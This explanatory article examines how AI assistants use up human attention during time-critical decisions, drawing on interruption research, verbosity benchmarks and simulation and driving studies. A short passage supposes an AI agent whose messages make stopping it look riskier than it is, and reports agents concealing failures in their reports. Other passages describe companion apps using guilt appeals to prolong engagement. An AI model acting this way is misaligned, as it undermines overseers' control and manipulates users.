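# How AI systems use up human attention during time-critical decisions

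## What does it mean for an AI to use up attention when time is short?

An AI system that talks, alerts, advises or asks for permission takes time and attention from the person it is meant to help. This usually matters little, but it matters more when the person has to make a decision before a deadline, because time spent on the AI leaves less time for the problem itself.

In an invented case, the payment service of an online shop begins to fail, and the engineer on call has about ten minutes before the queue of unprocessed orders fills up and the shop starts losing them. The engineer pastes an error message into a chat assistant and asks what is wrong. The assistant returns 300 words, with four possible causes, a paragraph on why the database is the most likely, a warning about restarting things in the wrong order, and an offer to draft a notice to customers. While the engineer is reading,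 the next screen shows that a second service is failing.

The engineer is the *operator*, the person responsible for a system or situation who must decide and act. Paramedics, pilots and drivers are also operators. The engineer faces a *time-critical decision*, one that loses most of its value, or does harm, if it comes after a deadline. The assistant is a *conversational agent*, an AI system that exchanges messages with a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. An *AI agent* also takes actions itself, such as running commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a chatbot gives one output per query, while an agent works through many steps and produces text about them faster than anyone can properly review it. The *attentional cost* of either system is the time and mental effort it takes from the operator's main task.

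Computers were using up people's attention during urgent decisions before chatbots existed. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes an example from NASA's Mission Control, where flight engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine developed a fault during a critical burn, they had to decide whether to continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, and halting too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The engineers' screens were filled with pressures, temperatures and voltages. The computer could easily display more numbers, but the engineers needed time to review each one, and a crowded screen could confuse them. Software in service from 1993 partly addressed this by varying how much detail it displayed about each engine system.

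### Delay, distraction and reframing

Delay is the easiest cost to see. The operator types, waits, reads and perhaps replies, and the clock runs throughout.

Distraction takes attention from a task without making the person stop it. The engineer with the chat window open keeps working on the outage but misses the second service turning red. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians for *From 911 to Hospital*, and 15 feared that AI would add to their mental load and disrupt their attention. One did not want to be "talking to the patient while staring at my phone". Four thought AI might take too long, especially if they had to check its answers against another source. These are mostly predictions, since the crews rarely use AI during a call. Seven also mentioned time or effort that AI had saved them, though they mostly described using it for training,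 study and paperwork.

Reframing means changing how a situation or its options are described, so that a person judges them differently. Once the assistant has named the database as the most likely cause, the engineer may read every later graph as evidence about the database. Mitchell and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A ten-word reply can reframe a situation without taking any extra time, so measuring delays or counting missed alarms will not detect the effect. Reframing can also be the most useful thing an assistant does, if the new description is right.

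### Where the cost comes from

AI systems probably use up much of this attention as a side effect of ordinary design. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, and counted the characters each model added beyond that answer. The prompts closest to an operator's needs asked for a single command or line of code, and many models added headings and explanation around it. This is probably because developers tune models on judgements of which answer is better, and both human-preference models and AI judges tend to favour the longer one. Some models also write more when they are uncertain.

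This outcome can occur without anyone intending it, and it is avoidable. The least wordy model in the test was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and the ten tersest models all had a typical excess below 90 characters, or roughly four seconds of reading. Typical excess varied about tenfold across all 76 models. A real question about an outage deserves an answer longer than one line, so the benchmark shows that models tend to pad their answers but doesn't measure how many seconds an operator loses to the padding.

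A developer may also design for engagement, so that people use a system longer or more often. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) defines an "engagement hook" as any tactic that extends a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. The paper checks 26 models for hooks and eight other unwelcome social behaviours, such as flattery. Grok-4.7, released in September 2026, failed 13.8% of the checks, compared with 67.3% for Grok-3, released nineteen months earlier. The open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60%. These rates combine all nine behaviours, and the test messages are casual chat.

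The clearest evidence of hooks comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, analysed 1,200 farewells across six such apps and found that the apps answered 37% of them with a guilt appeal, a teasing hint or a similar tactic. In their experiments, manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, through anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. The study deliberately excluded general-purpose assistants. Milder versions appear elsewhere. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to language models for mental health support, one user remarked that "every chat ends with a series of questions", and another had told a chatbot to stop but found that it still had the last word. For the engineer with ten minutes, a closing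 question adds a few words to read and a small decision about whether to answer. None of these studies has evidence on whether developers of workplace assistants add such questions to prolong use.

The remaining possibility is that the model tends to push towards a particular outcome, whatever its developer intended. For example, training could leave an AI agent with a tendency to keep its task running, and its messages to the operator could then make stopping look riskier than it is. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. An operator deciding whether to halt an agent may have little information beyond such reports. However, misleading reports are weak evidence of any aim, because careless summarising can also produce them.

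The operator often cannot tell which of these is behind a given message, and loses the same number of seconds whichever it is. They need different remedies, however. A length limit reduces padding but does not stop a model from steering the operator, because it can do that in one short sentence.

### Why attention runs out

Reading speed is limited because the eyes take in only seven or eight letters at each stop and jump to a new spot about four times a second. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Speech is slower, at 140 to 180 words a minute in audiobooks, and a listener has little control over the pace. A voice assistant leaves the operator's eyes free, but it takes longer to deliver the same words.

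The operator also cannot read and watch at once. People can fully attend to only one stream of information at a time and must switch between streams, according to *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review for NASA by Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan (2015). They can carry little across each switch, because working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, has room for only three to five meaningful items in young adults, according to *The Magical Mystery Four*. A reply that lists four possible causes could fill working memory before the operator has added anything from the other screen.

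Stress makes this worse. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Dang, 2017), a commentary on a meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, reports that acute stress impaired working memory and the ability to switch between tasks. The effects on inhibition, the ability to suppress a response or ignore something irrelevant, were mixed, and Dang disputes how the meta-analysis sorted the tests. Stress also narrows attention. According to *Impact of a stress coping strategy on perceived stress levels and performance*, a trial with simulated resuscitations, this can help with an easy task, but people risk missing important information and deciding with too little of it. Psychologists disagree about why attention narrows. Emotional arousal may cause it, or, as the review *Myths of trauma memory* notes, a shocking sight may both seize attention and cause the emotion.

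Anxious people are also easier to distract. Dismukes and colleagues describe their attention as controlled less by their goals and more by whatever is loud, sudden or threatening. A stressed operator might therefore miss a useful message in a side panel but be unable to ignore a useless one that flashes. They caution that most of the supporting experiments used simple laboratory tasks and tested few experts. Well-practised skills hold up better under stress because they need little attention, but discussing an unfamiliar fault with a chat assistant is not that kind of skill.

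### Ten minutes, worked through

Back to the payment failure. The numbers here are illustrative, and only the reading speed comes from research.

At about 240 words a minute, a 300-word reply takes 75 seconds to read. Typing the question takes another 20 seconds and waiting for the reply takes 10, so one exchange takes 105 seconds. Three exchanges take 315 seconds, over half of the 600 available. The engineer has 4 minutes 45 seconds left to look, decide and act.

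| Three exchanges, each with 30 seconds of typing and waiting | Total time | Share of ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 300-word replies, read at 240 words a minute | 315 seconds | 53% |
| 300-word replies, read at 175 words a minute | 399 seconds | 66% |
| 300-word replies, heard at 160 words a minute | 428 seconds | 71% |
| 50-word replies, read at 240 words a minute | 128 seconds | 21% |

An experienced engineer might scan for the one useful command and finish sooner. Dense technical text could just as well slow the reading down.

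Using half the available time on a conversation can still be worthwhile. Suppose the repair takes two minutes once the engineer knows the cause, and finding the cause alone would take nine. The unaided engineer finishes at minute eleven, too late. With the assistant, the engineer spends 315 seconds on the conversation and 90 checking the answer, then makes the repair and finishes at 8 minutes 45 seconds. The conversation takes 315 seconds but shortens the rest of the work by 450. Now suppose the fault is familiar and the engineer could find it alone in three minutes, finishing the repair at minute five. The same conversation would delay the finish to 8:45, adding nearly four minutes of failed payments and leaving very little time for a second attempt.

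A conversation can also save time by preventing an error. If the wrong repair takes 30 minutes to undo, and the conversation cuts the chance of choosing it from 30% to 10%, the average saving is six minutes. That is more than the 315 seconds the conversation takes, even if the diagnosis goes no faster. By the same calculation, bad advice adds time if it makes the wrong repair more likely. When there is a hard deadline, the chance of making the right repair before minute ten matters more than the average time saved, and a conversation that usually saves time but sometimes drags on could lower that chance.

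Horvitz and Barry put the general rule in terms of expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

*Net value of showing more = expected utility of the action chosen with the extra information, taken later − expected utility of the action chosen without it, taken sooner*

Extra information that would not change the action has no benefit and only adds delay. By this rule, a third reply that confirms what the engineer was about to do has negative value. That seems a little harsh, since confirmation can end a hesitation, and Horvitz and Barry allow for a version in which the delay depends on how unsure the operator is. Applying the rule is a harder problem. Horvitz and Barry could estimate what each reading was worth because they had a detailed probabilistic model of the Shuttle's engines, whereas a general chat assistant has only the error message that the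 engineer pasted in.

### The operator without the AI

Each of these calculations compares the conversation with the same operator working alone, who also loses time and makes mistakes. Dismukes and colleagues identified 212 crew errors in 12 airline accidents, none of which involved a conversational agent. Crews failed to understand or assess the situation in 50 of these errors, handled competing tasks poorly in 36, and forgot required actions in another 36. Because the study covered only accidents, its figures can't be used to estimate how often crews err in emergencies that end well, but they do show what goes wrong when attention fails. An assistant that kept track of the checklist might have prevented some of these errors.

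Ambulance crews already work from bad information. Of the 25 clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed, 19 described reports that became distorted as they passed from caller to dispatcher to crew, and one had repeatedly been sent to a call for abdominal pain and found a patient in cardiac arrest. When crews need advice, they ask a partner, then a supervisor, or they phone a doctor, and a poor connection can delay the call. A fair test of an AI assistant would give comparable operators the same emergency and deadline, let the group without the assistant use the colleagues and manuals they normally rely on, and record whether each group took the right action in time.

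## What does an interruption cost a person working against the clock?

Researchers have rarely run that test with a conversational agent, but psychologists have spent decades interrupting people's work with phone calls, pop-up tasks and questions from colleagues, and timing how long they take to recover. None of the interruptions in this section came from an AI, so the evidence applies to AI messages only by analogy.

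### From the alert to the first action back

Suppose the engineer with the failing payment service is comparing two error logs when the phone rings. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) divides what follows into stages. The ring is the alert. The *interruption lag* is the time between the alert and the start of the second task, here the phone call. The engineer can use it to finish a step or make a mental note. The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of the call and the engineer's first action on the logs. Even after a quick return, the engineer might repeat a check, skip one, or forget about the comparison altogether.

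To measure the benefit of the interruption lag, Trafton and colleagues had 17 staff of the US Naval Research Laboratory plan tank missions on a computer. The software interrupted each person 30 times with a half-minute task of sorting radar contacts into hostile and neutral. Eight people got an eight-second warning before each interruption, and nine got none. The warned group prepared aloud, without being told to, on an average of 13.5 of the 30 occasions, compared with 3.1 in the unwarned group. In the first 20-minute session, the warning saved about four seconds each time people returned to planning. By the second session the difference was no longer reliable, because the unwarned group had become faster with practice.

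At best, the warning saved four seconds but took eight. Trafton and colleagues think one or two seconds would have worked as well, though they did not test this. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites evidence that two seconds of preparation can help on some tasks.

### Why returning takes time

The best-known explanation is the memory-for-goals account, which Altmann and Trafton set out in *Memory for goals* (2002). A goal here is an intention to do something, such as "compare the logs". Altmann and Trafton argue that people keep goals in ordinary memory, where they fade like anything else. Each goal has a level of activation, and the most active one directs behaviour. Trafton and colleagues give a simplified formula:

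*Activation = ln(n / √T)*

Here *n* is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, *T* is the time since the goal was formed, and ln is the natural logarithm. A goal grows stronger each time the person calls it to mind and weakens in between.

The following numbers are invented. The engineer thinks about the logs ten times in ten seconds, which gives them an activation of 1.15. During the 30-second call that follows, the engineer thinks about the caller's question 15 times. By the end of the call, activation has fallen to 0.46 for the logs and is 1.01 for the question, so the engineer hangs up still thinking about the question. If the engineer had thought about the logs four more times in the two seconds before picking up, their activation would have been 0.77 after the call, still lower than the question's.

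Altmann and Trafton think a cue has to supply the rest of the activation the goal needs. A cue is something the person associates with the goal, such as a highlighted line in the log, and noticing it makes the goal more active. It has to be available both when the person leaves the task and when they return. The naval staff seem to have prepared with this in mind, since 79% of their spoken preparations referred to something visible on the screen. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the wrong goal is sometimes the most active, and the person then repeats or skips a step.

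A rival account holds that the mind suppresses the old task to make room for the new one, and must overcome that suppression to resume the old task. There is good evidence for such inhibition when people switch between simple tasks. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023) tested for it after interruptions in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, which reports three experiments with data from 48 people each. Participants classified digits in a fixed sequence of steps and were sometimes interrupted by a different classification task. After an interruption, they were faster at returning to the step they had just done than at moving on to a new one, by 138, 159 and 201 milliseconds, whereas suppression of that step should have made them slower. The step had apparently stayed active during the interruption, which counts against inhibition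 of that step, although people might still suppress the task as a whole.

Memory for goals has difficulties of its own. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, gave people a sequence of six digit classifications and interrupted some runs with two or four seconds of sorting letters. In the 42 people whose data they analysed, the first step back took 1,857 milliseconds, compared with 1,311 for the same step in an uninterrupted run. The extra time depended on where the interruption fell:

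| Interruption came before | Extra time on the first step back |
|---|---|
| Second step | 485 milliseconds |
| Third step | 639 milliseconds |
| Fourth step | 515 milliseconds |

The time lost to an interruption peaked at the third step, the only position that differed reliably from the others. According to the memory-for-goals account, it should have kept rising, because each completed step leaves another memory trace to confuse with the latest one. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that participants had grouped the six steps into two sets of three, which made it easier to recover from an interruption between the sets. Recovery at that point was about an eighth of a second faster.

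The errors in this experiment may matter more than the delays. People chose the wrong step 7.3% of the time after an interruption, compared with 1.5% otherwise. They had lost their place, but when they chose the right step, they were no worse at carrying it out.

Longer or more complex interruptions can be more disruptive. In another step-by-step task, reported in *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym*, people chose the wrong step after 6.8% of short interruptions and 22.3% of long ones. Hodgetts and Jones found that people solving a simple planning puzzle took longer to recover their goal after a more complex interruption.

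### When interruptions keep coming

An operator in an emergency rarely faces just one interruption. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) gave four groups of students a five-step task, interrupted them 24, 72, 72 or 214 times in total, and analysed data from 89 people. The most-interrupted group was faster than the least-interrupted group on the first step after an interruption (1,682 milliseconds compared with 2,344) and lost its place less often (4% of cases compared with 13.7%).

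When nothing interrupted them, people in the frequently interrupted group took 1,456 milliseconds over a step, compared with 1,048 in the least-interrupted group. Radović and colleagues conclude that people who expect interruptions keep themselves ready for the next one, and that this readiness slows their other work. Timing only the return to the task would have hidden this slowdown and made frequent interruptions seem beneficial.

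Earlier findings conflict. Radović and colleagues describe an experiment by Speier and colleagues in which people solved business problems more slowly and with more errors when they were interrupted 12 times per problem instead of four. Solving such problems requires holding many facts in mind, so it is probably more like diagnosing an outage than entering a memorised sequence of five key presses is.

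### Interruptions in the hospital

Costs under a second would hardly matter to an engineer with ten minutes. In more realistic tasks, some of the costs are much larger.

Jones, Wilkins and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study on the impact of clinical interruptions*, asked 26 residents (doctors in specialist training) to put a catheter into a neck vein on a mannequin, using ultrasound to guide the needle. During the procedure, someone phoned to say that the patient's potassium was dangerously high. The call came while 11 of the residents were cleaning the skin, which is easy, and just as the needle went in for the other 15. Those interrupted while cleaning took a median of 44 seconds and one attempt to reach the vein, and none of them punctured the carotid artery. Those interrupted as the needle went in took a median of 148 seconds and two attempts, and two of them punctured the artery.

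Every resident received a call, so the study compares calls at a bad moment with calls at a better one and has no uninterrupted group. The clock started when the needle went in, so the 148 seconds include any time the residents spent dealing with the call. Jones and colleagues meant to randomise the residents but accidentally assigned 85% of them by simple alternation. The person scoring the videos could see which group each resident was in, and the overall scores did not differ reliably between the groups. The times also varied widely, with the middle half of the second group taking between 60 and 361 seconds. The study makes it plausible that a call at the wrong moment can delay a trainee by a minute or more, but the exact figure is uncertain.

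In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, Drew, Williams and colleagues (2018) tested 18 radiologists on their usual work. They had 45 minutes to read 11 scans and X-rays while wearing eye-tracking glasses. About three minutes into certain difficult scans, the phone rang and a recording of a doctor asked them to look at another patient's images, which took 2.2 minutes on average. After the first call, radiologists spent 11.1 minutes on the interrupted scan, compared with 8.8 on a similar one without a call. Those times exclude the work on the second patient, so the interruption delayed the radiologists by about twice as long as they spent dealing with it.

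The second call added no measurable time (7.0 minutes with it and 7.1 without). In a second experiment, 16 radiologists stopped to fill in a short form, which added no measurable time either. The form was a briefer interruption and involved no medical images, and either difference could explain the result.

Interruptions did not reliably change the radiologists' accuracy. In the first pair of scans, they got eight of the 18 interrupted scans right and 11 of the 18 uninterrupted ones, a gap that could easily be chance in a group this small. One scan showed a fractured breastbone, and one of eight interrupted radiologists found it, compared with six of ten uninterrupted ones. Drew and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards and advise caution about it. The pattern would make sense, though, because searching an image depends partly on remembering which areas one has already searched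 (*A registered report on interruptions during visual search*).

Eye-tracking showed that in the half-minute after an interruption, the radiologists looked less at the scan and more at the screen with their dictated notes, apparently to check what they had already covered. The notes served as the kind of cue that Altmann and Trafton describe. Checking them probably protected the radiologists from larger errors but left them less time to look at the images.

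### Three experiments that found no loss of accuracy

In *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) tried three times to show that interruptions make doctors misdiagnose patients, and did not succeed. The doctors were residents in Saudi Arabia, who read descriptions of real cases on a computer and typed the most likely diagnosis.

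| Experiment | Interruption | Accuracy, interrupted vs not | Seconds per case, interrupted vs not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (42 residents) | Word puzzle or anagram, in half the cases | 0.88 vs 0.91 out of 2 | 388 vs 319 |
| 2 (78 residents) | Written request from a colleague | 0.95 vs 0.94 out of 2 | 699 vs 505 |
| 3 (30 residents) | The same requests, under time pressure | 42% vs 37% of cases | 98 vs 82 |

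Each experiment fixed a weakness in the one before. In the first, the interruptions were puzzles unrelated to medicine, and residents could reread the whole case afterwards. In the second, a nurse, pharmacist or intern asked for advice about another patient, and residents could not go back to the first half of the case. The third added a progress display that always showed the resident falling behind. Interrupted residents took longer in all three experiments, but the difference was statistically reliable only in the second, where it was 194 seconds. It is unclear how much of that time residents spent writing their replies. Alajaji and colleagues note that interrupted doctors were also slower but no less accurate in an earlier experiment by Monteiro and colleagues.

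These results deserve as much weight as the positive ones. The samples were small, but the results are still informative. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the second experiment could have missed a loss of up to about 0.15 points, or a sixth of the score, and the third a loss of up to about three percentage points. Large harm to this kind of diagnosis therefore looks unlikely.

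Much of the conflict between these findings comes from the difference between losing one's place and losing one's judgement. In the laboratory tasks, interruptions disrupted people's memory of which step came next. Inserting a catheter also involves steps in a set order, and the needle can move while the doctor is listening to a phone call. A written case has few steps to keep track of. Alajaji and colleagues suggest that residents may have settled on a likely diagnosis from the patient's history before the interruption, and then needed only to check it against the test results. Similarly, *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches* reports that people resume a visual search quickly when the same display returns, probably because they formed a hypothesis at first sight and go back to test it.

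Visible cues help explain the radiologists' recovery and the results of the first experiment, where the full case reappeared. They explain less well the results of the second and third experiments, where the earlier page was gone.

Residents in the first two experiments had no time limit, so they could take as long as they needed to recover from an interruption. In the third, a fake display made them feel rushed, but nothing cut them off. Interrupted residents still took 19% longer on average, although that could be chance. If people protect their accuracy by working more slowly, a real deadline would force them to choose between accuracy and finishing on time. None of these experiments set a deadline for each decision, so the null results are less reassuring than they first appear for an operator whose time is running out.

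### Evidence from emergency departments

Field studies observe people under the real pressure that these experiments lack, but they are poor at isolating causes. In *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 mostly observational studies. These linked interruptions to heavier workload, delays in triage (sorting patients by urgency) and poorer awareness of the situation. Only one, by Westbrook and colleagues, measured errors in the work itself. Emergency doctors made more errors when they were interrupted, multitasking or tired, or had less working-memory capacity. No study in the review established that interruptions harmed patients.

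Crowded shifts bring more interruptions and also more mistakes for other reasons, which makes it hard to tell how many mistakes the interruptions cause. Several of the studies did little to separate these effects. One also found that staff misjudged how often interruptions happened, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask operators how often a system interrupts them.

The review also describes interruptions that staff needed, such as urgent information or a call to a sicker patient. In the catheter experiment, for example, the call that delayed the residents reported a dangerous potassium level. A doctor who never received it would have finished sooner but wouldn't have known about the potassium. The evidence that such interruptions improve outcomes is as limited as the evidence that other interruptions cause harm.

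People seem to weigh their own time pressure against a colleague's when deciding whether to accept an interruption. In *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions* (Knight, Palada and colleagues, 2025), 312 participants played a nurse on a simulated ward, working alongside a computer-run colleague. The study measured time pressure as the time a nurse's remaining tasks required, divided by the time available. Participants were more likely to accept an interruption when the colleague was under more pressure than they were. When they wanted help, they tended to interrupt, and time pressure affected that choice only when it was very high.

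### From phone calls to AI messages

An AI interruption is most like a phone call when it is an alert or an approval prompt that the operator did not ask for. The operator has to stop, deal with something else and then find their place again. When an engineer chooses to ask a chat assistant a question, however, they can finish a step first and leave the logs open. Returning to the work should then be easier, although reading the answer takes just as long.

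The laboratory figures do not carry over directly to this setting. If each of 20 messages in ten minutes delayed the next action by 0.6 seconds, the total delay would be 12 seconds, or 2% of the time available. Reading one 300-word reply takes 75 seconds. The radiologists' first phone call is more worrying, because returning to work after it took them over two minutes, but the second call caused no such delay. Nobody yet knows which of these cases an engineer's return from a chat window most resembles. It probably depends on how much the engineer was holding in mind and whether the screen still shows it. If returning takes a long time, the timing of a message matters as well as its length. The section on safeguards covers ways to control that timing.

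The interruptions in these experiments concerned letters, radar contacts, another patient or a separate problem, whereas an AI's message during an outage is usually about the outage. It might remind the engineer of the next step and so make up for the interruption, or it might be so similar to the engineer's own half-finished reasoning that the engineer mixes up the two. None of the experiments tested an interruption meant to help with the task it interrupted.

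Finally, an outage continues while the engineer is reading. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* observes that theories of interruption come mainly from static tasks, which stay unchanged until the person returns. In the changing task it studied, people with more working-memory capacity resumed more accurately but no faster, although the memory-for-goals theory predicts both. An engineer returning to a live system has to recall the earlier situation and find out what has happened since. The chat history can help with recall, but it describes the system as it was when the engineer typed the question.

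## How much attention does a conversational assistant take during a task?

The phone calls and pop-up tasks in the interruption experiments took people away from their work completely. An assistant in a window beside the work, or a voice assistant in a car, can take attention while the person continues the task, and a few recent experiments have measured how much. The one most like the engineer's ten minutes is a military simulation, because its emergencies arrived at set times, whether or not participants had finished reading.

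### An assistant beside a tactical map

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people guarded a simulated site with and without help from a language model. CAE, a company that makes training simulators, ran the study with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Each participant commanded a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Intruders, attacks and false alarms appeared on a map. Participants investigated a threat by sending any unit to it, which revealed what it was, and resolved it by sending all the right units.

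The assistant combined three OpenAI models. One wrote an overall plan before the scenario began. Another read the log of events and, when something changed, posted a suggested next step within about ten seconds. The third answered typed questions. New text therefore kept appearing on the screen even when the participant had not asked for it.

Ten CAE employees with no military experience each completed four runs. Low-demand runs had five threats, one after another over ten minutes. High-demand runs had 14, and several could be active at once. Participants did each kind of run once with the assistant and once without it, in varying order, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

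| | Low demand: without → with assistant | High demand: without → with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the simulation | 363 → 269 seconds | 386 → 312 seconds |
| Time looking at event messages | 113 → 74 seconds | 92 → 65 seconds |
| Time looking at the assistant | 109 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Threats investigated | 100% → 96% | 83.6% → 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% → 76% | 42.1% → 41.4% |
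| Average time to investigate | 41 → 48 seconds | 73 → 73 seconds |
| Average time to resolve | 69 → 90 seconds | 64 → 51 seconds |

Participants spent about 20% of their time looking at the assistant. They watched the simulation 26% less than they did without the assistant when demand was low, and 19% less when demand was high. In the low-demand runs, they spent 133 fewer seconds looking at the simulation and event messages, but only 109 seconds looking at the assistant. They may have spent the other 24 seconds looking down at the keyboard.

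Participants spent very little of this time talking with the assistant. In an average run, they answered four yes-or-no questions from the assistant, such as whether they wanted a detailed explanation, and typed about one question of their own. They must have spent most of the time reading suggestions and checking for new ones.

Under high demand, the share of threats investigated fell from 83.6% to 67.1%, or from nearly 12 of the 14 threats to between nine and ten. Of the eight comparisons of performance with and without the assistant, only this one showed a reliable difference. By a rough calculation, the difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the higher chance of a false positive across eight comparisons.

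The share of threats resolved and the response times did not change significantly, but these measures could miss a loss of attention. The average time to investigate includes only the threats that participants reached, so threats they missed altogether do not lengthen it. The share resolved may have depended more on the number of units than on attention, since participants had five units for 14 threats.

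Price and colleagues write in their discussion that distraction had "a meaningful performance impact", but in their conclusion they call performance "comparable across conditions". The investigation figures fit the first description better, although the study can't show that looking at the assistant caused the particular misses. The statistics also contain errors. Several printed F values, which summarise the differences between all four kinds of run, are far too small for the p values beside them. The conclusions here rest on the direct comparisons of each participant with and without the assistant, which don't have this problem.

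The study is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Its participants were ten novices learning an unfamiliar system, and the researchers had encouraged them to use the assistant and help find its limitations, which probably increased the time they spent on it. The assistant ran in a plain command-line window full of dense text. It used models from 2024 and made things up, including armed units that did not exist. It also had no information about units' locations, so it could not advise on which one was closest.

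The assistant also had little chance to help, because nearly every threat required the same response, which was to send a suitable unit and leave it there. The experiment therefore measured the burden of using an assistant in a task where it could offer little benefit. Newer models would probably give better suggestions, but participants would still have to read them.

### Talking to an assistant while driving

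Speech might avoid much of this demand on attention, because the operator can keep watching the situation while listening. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on public roads with Gemini Live, Google's spoken assistant. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, carried out the study. Google paid for it, helped conceive it and employed two of its five authors.

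The researchers recruited 32 drivers to fill 24 places, and sent them around a town in Maryland on a route with little traffic and no highways. Drivers followed a map on the car's screen throughout. At different times they did nothing else, held a hands-free phone call, asked Gemini a single question, or had a longer conversation with it. They also did a deliberately hard memory task, in which they judged whether sums were correct while remembering a growing list of words.

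Monk and colleagues used the *detection response task*, a standard test in driving research, to estimate how much attention the drivers had left over. A small device on the driver's collarbone buzzes every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a switch on one finger after each buzz. Failing to respond within 2.5 seconds counts as a miss. Drivers miss more buzzes when a conversation takes up more of their attention.

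An eye tracker measured glances at the car's screen. The US road safety regulator and the main association of carmakers advise keeping each glance away from the road to two seconds or less. They based this limit on recordings of everyday driving and wrote it for tasks that involve looking at and touching a screen. The regulator has never published guidelines for voice systems, so researchers use the screen limits instead.

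| Task, in addition to driving | Buzzes missed | Average glance at the screen | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route guidance only | 28.7% | 0.58 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
| One question to Gemini | 44.5% | 0.70 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Conversation with Gemini | 43.0% | 0.63 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| Hard memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 seconds | 19.1 seconds |

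Talking to Gemini took about as much attention as talking on the phone. Drivers missed about 50% more buzzes during either one than with route guidance alone. Longer conversations with Gemini were reliably less demanding than the memory task. Drivers also missed fewer buzzes when asking Gemini single questions than during the memory task, but that difference could be due to chance. Monk and colleagues note that the detection task separates very easy tasks from very hard ones well but ranks those in between poorly, so it could have failed to detect a modest difference between Gemini and a phone call.

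A match with phone calls is good news only if phone calls do little harm, and the evidence on that conflicts. Experiments consistently find that drivers in conversation react more slowly to hazards and notice fewer things at the edge of their vision, but large studies that record everyday driving have not linked hands-free conversation to more crashes. Monk and colleagues suggest that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving a bigger gap to the car ahead, or going quiet when the road gets difficult. The engineer with the failing payment service can stop talking to an assistant but can't slow the outage down, so the crash record is less reassuring for an operator with a deadline than for a driver.

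The study also provides little evidence about emergencies. When a student driver stopped abruptly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the task until the participant felt ready to go on. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the experiment mostly measured conversation when nothing urgent was happening.

The average glance was well below two seconds in every case, although some individual glances may have been longer. Guidelines also limit the total time a driver looks away from the road during a task. The regulator's limit is 12 seconds and the carmakers' is 20. Single questions to Gemini met both, with an average total of 5.6 seconds. Longer conversations averaged 10.1 seconds and met the carmakers' limit, but they failed the regulator's, which requires at least 85% of drivers to stay below 12 seconds.

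Single questions passed largely because they took only about 35 seconds. During them, drivers looked at the screen for roughly 15% of the time, compared with 8% during longer conversations and 5% with route guidance alone. This is probably because starting Gemini took two taps on the screen, and starting and stopping take up most of a short exchange. Between glances, drivers looked at the road for an average of only 3.9 seconds. Monk and colleagues cite research suggesting that six seconds is enough for drivers to regain awareness of the traffic, and single questions were the only task with a shorter average.

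Eye tracking can be misleading on its own, because a driver can look straight ahead while paying attention to something else. During the memory task, drivers kept their eyes on the road for 19 seconds at a stretch, longer than during any other task, but they missed more than half of the buzzes. For the same reason, an eye tracker would probably have underestimated how much attention the assistant in the tactical simulation took if it had spoken its suggestions aloud.

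### Guidance and alerts that arrive unasked

Two aviation studies tested assistants that sent pilots helpful messages during a task without waiting for a question. These exchanges were not full conversations, and the two studies had very different results.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried to match guidance to the pilot's mental workload. Eight licensed pilots worked through part of the preflight checklist for a Black Hawk helicopter in virtual reality, wearing a sensor that tracked blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Software used the readings to estimate whether the pilot's memory, attention and perception were underloaded, overloaded or in between. A small language model then chose how much detail to include in the next instruction and whether to give it as text, as speech or as a virtual hand pointing at the right control. The guidance appeared if the pilot had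 not made a correct move for ten seconds.

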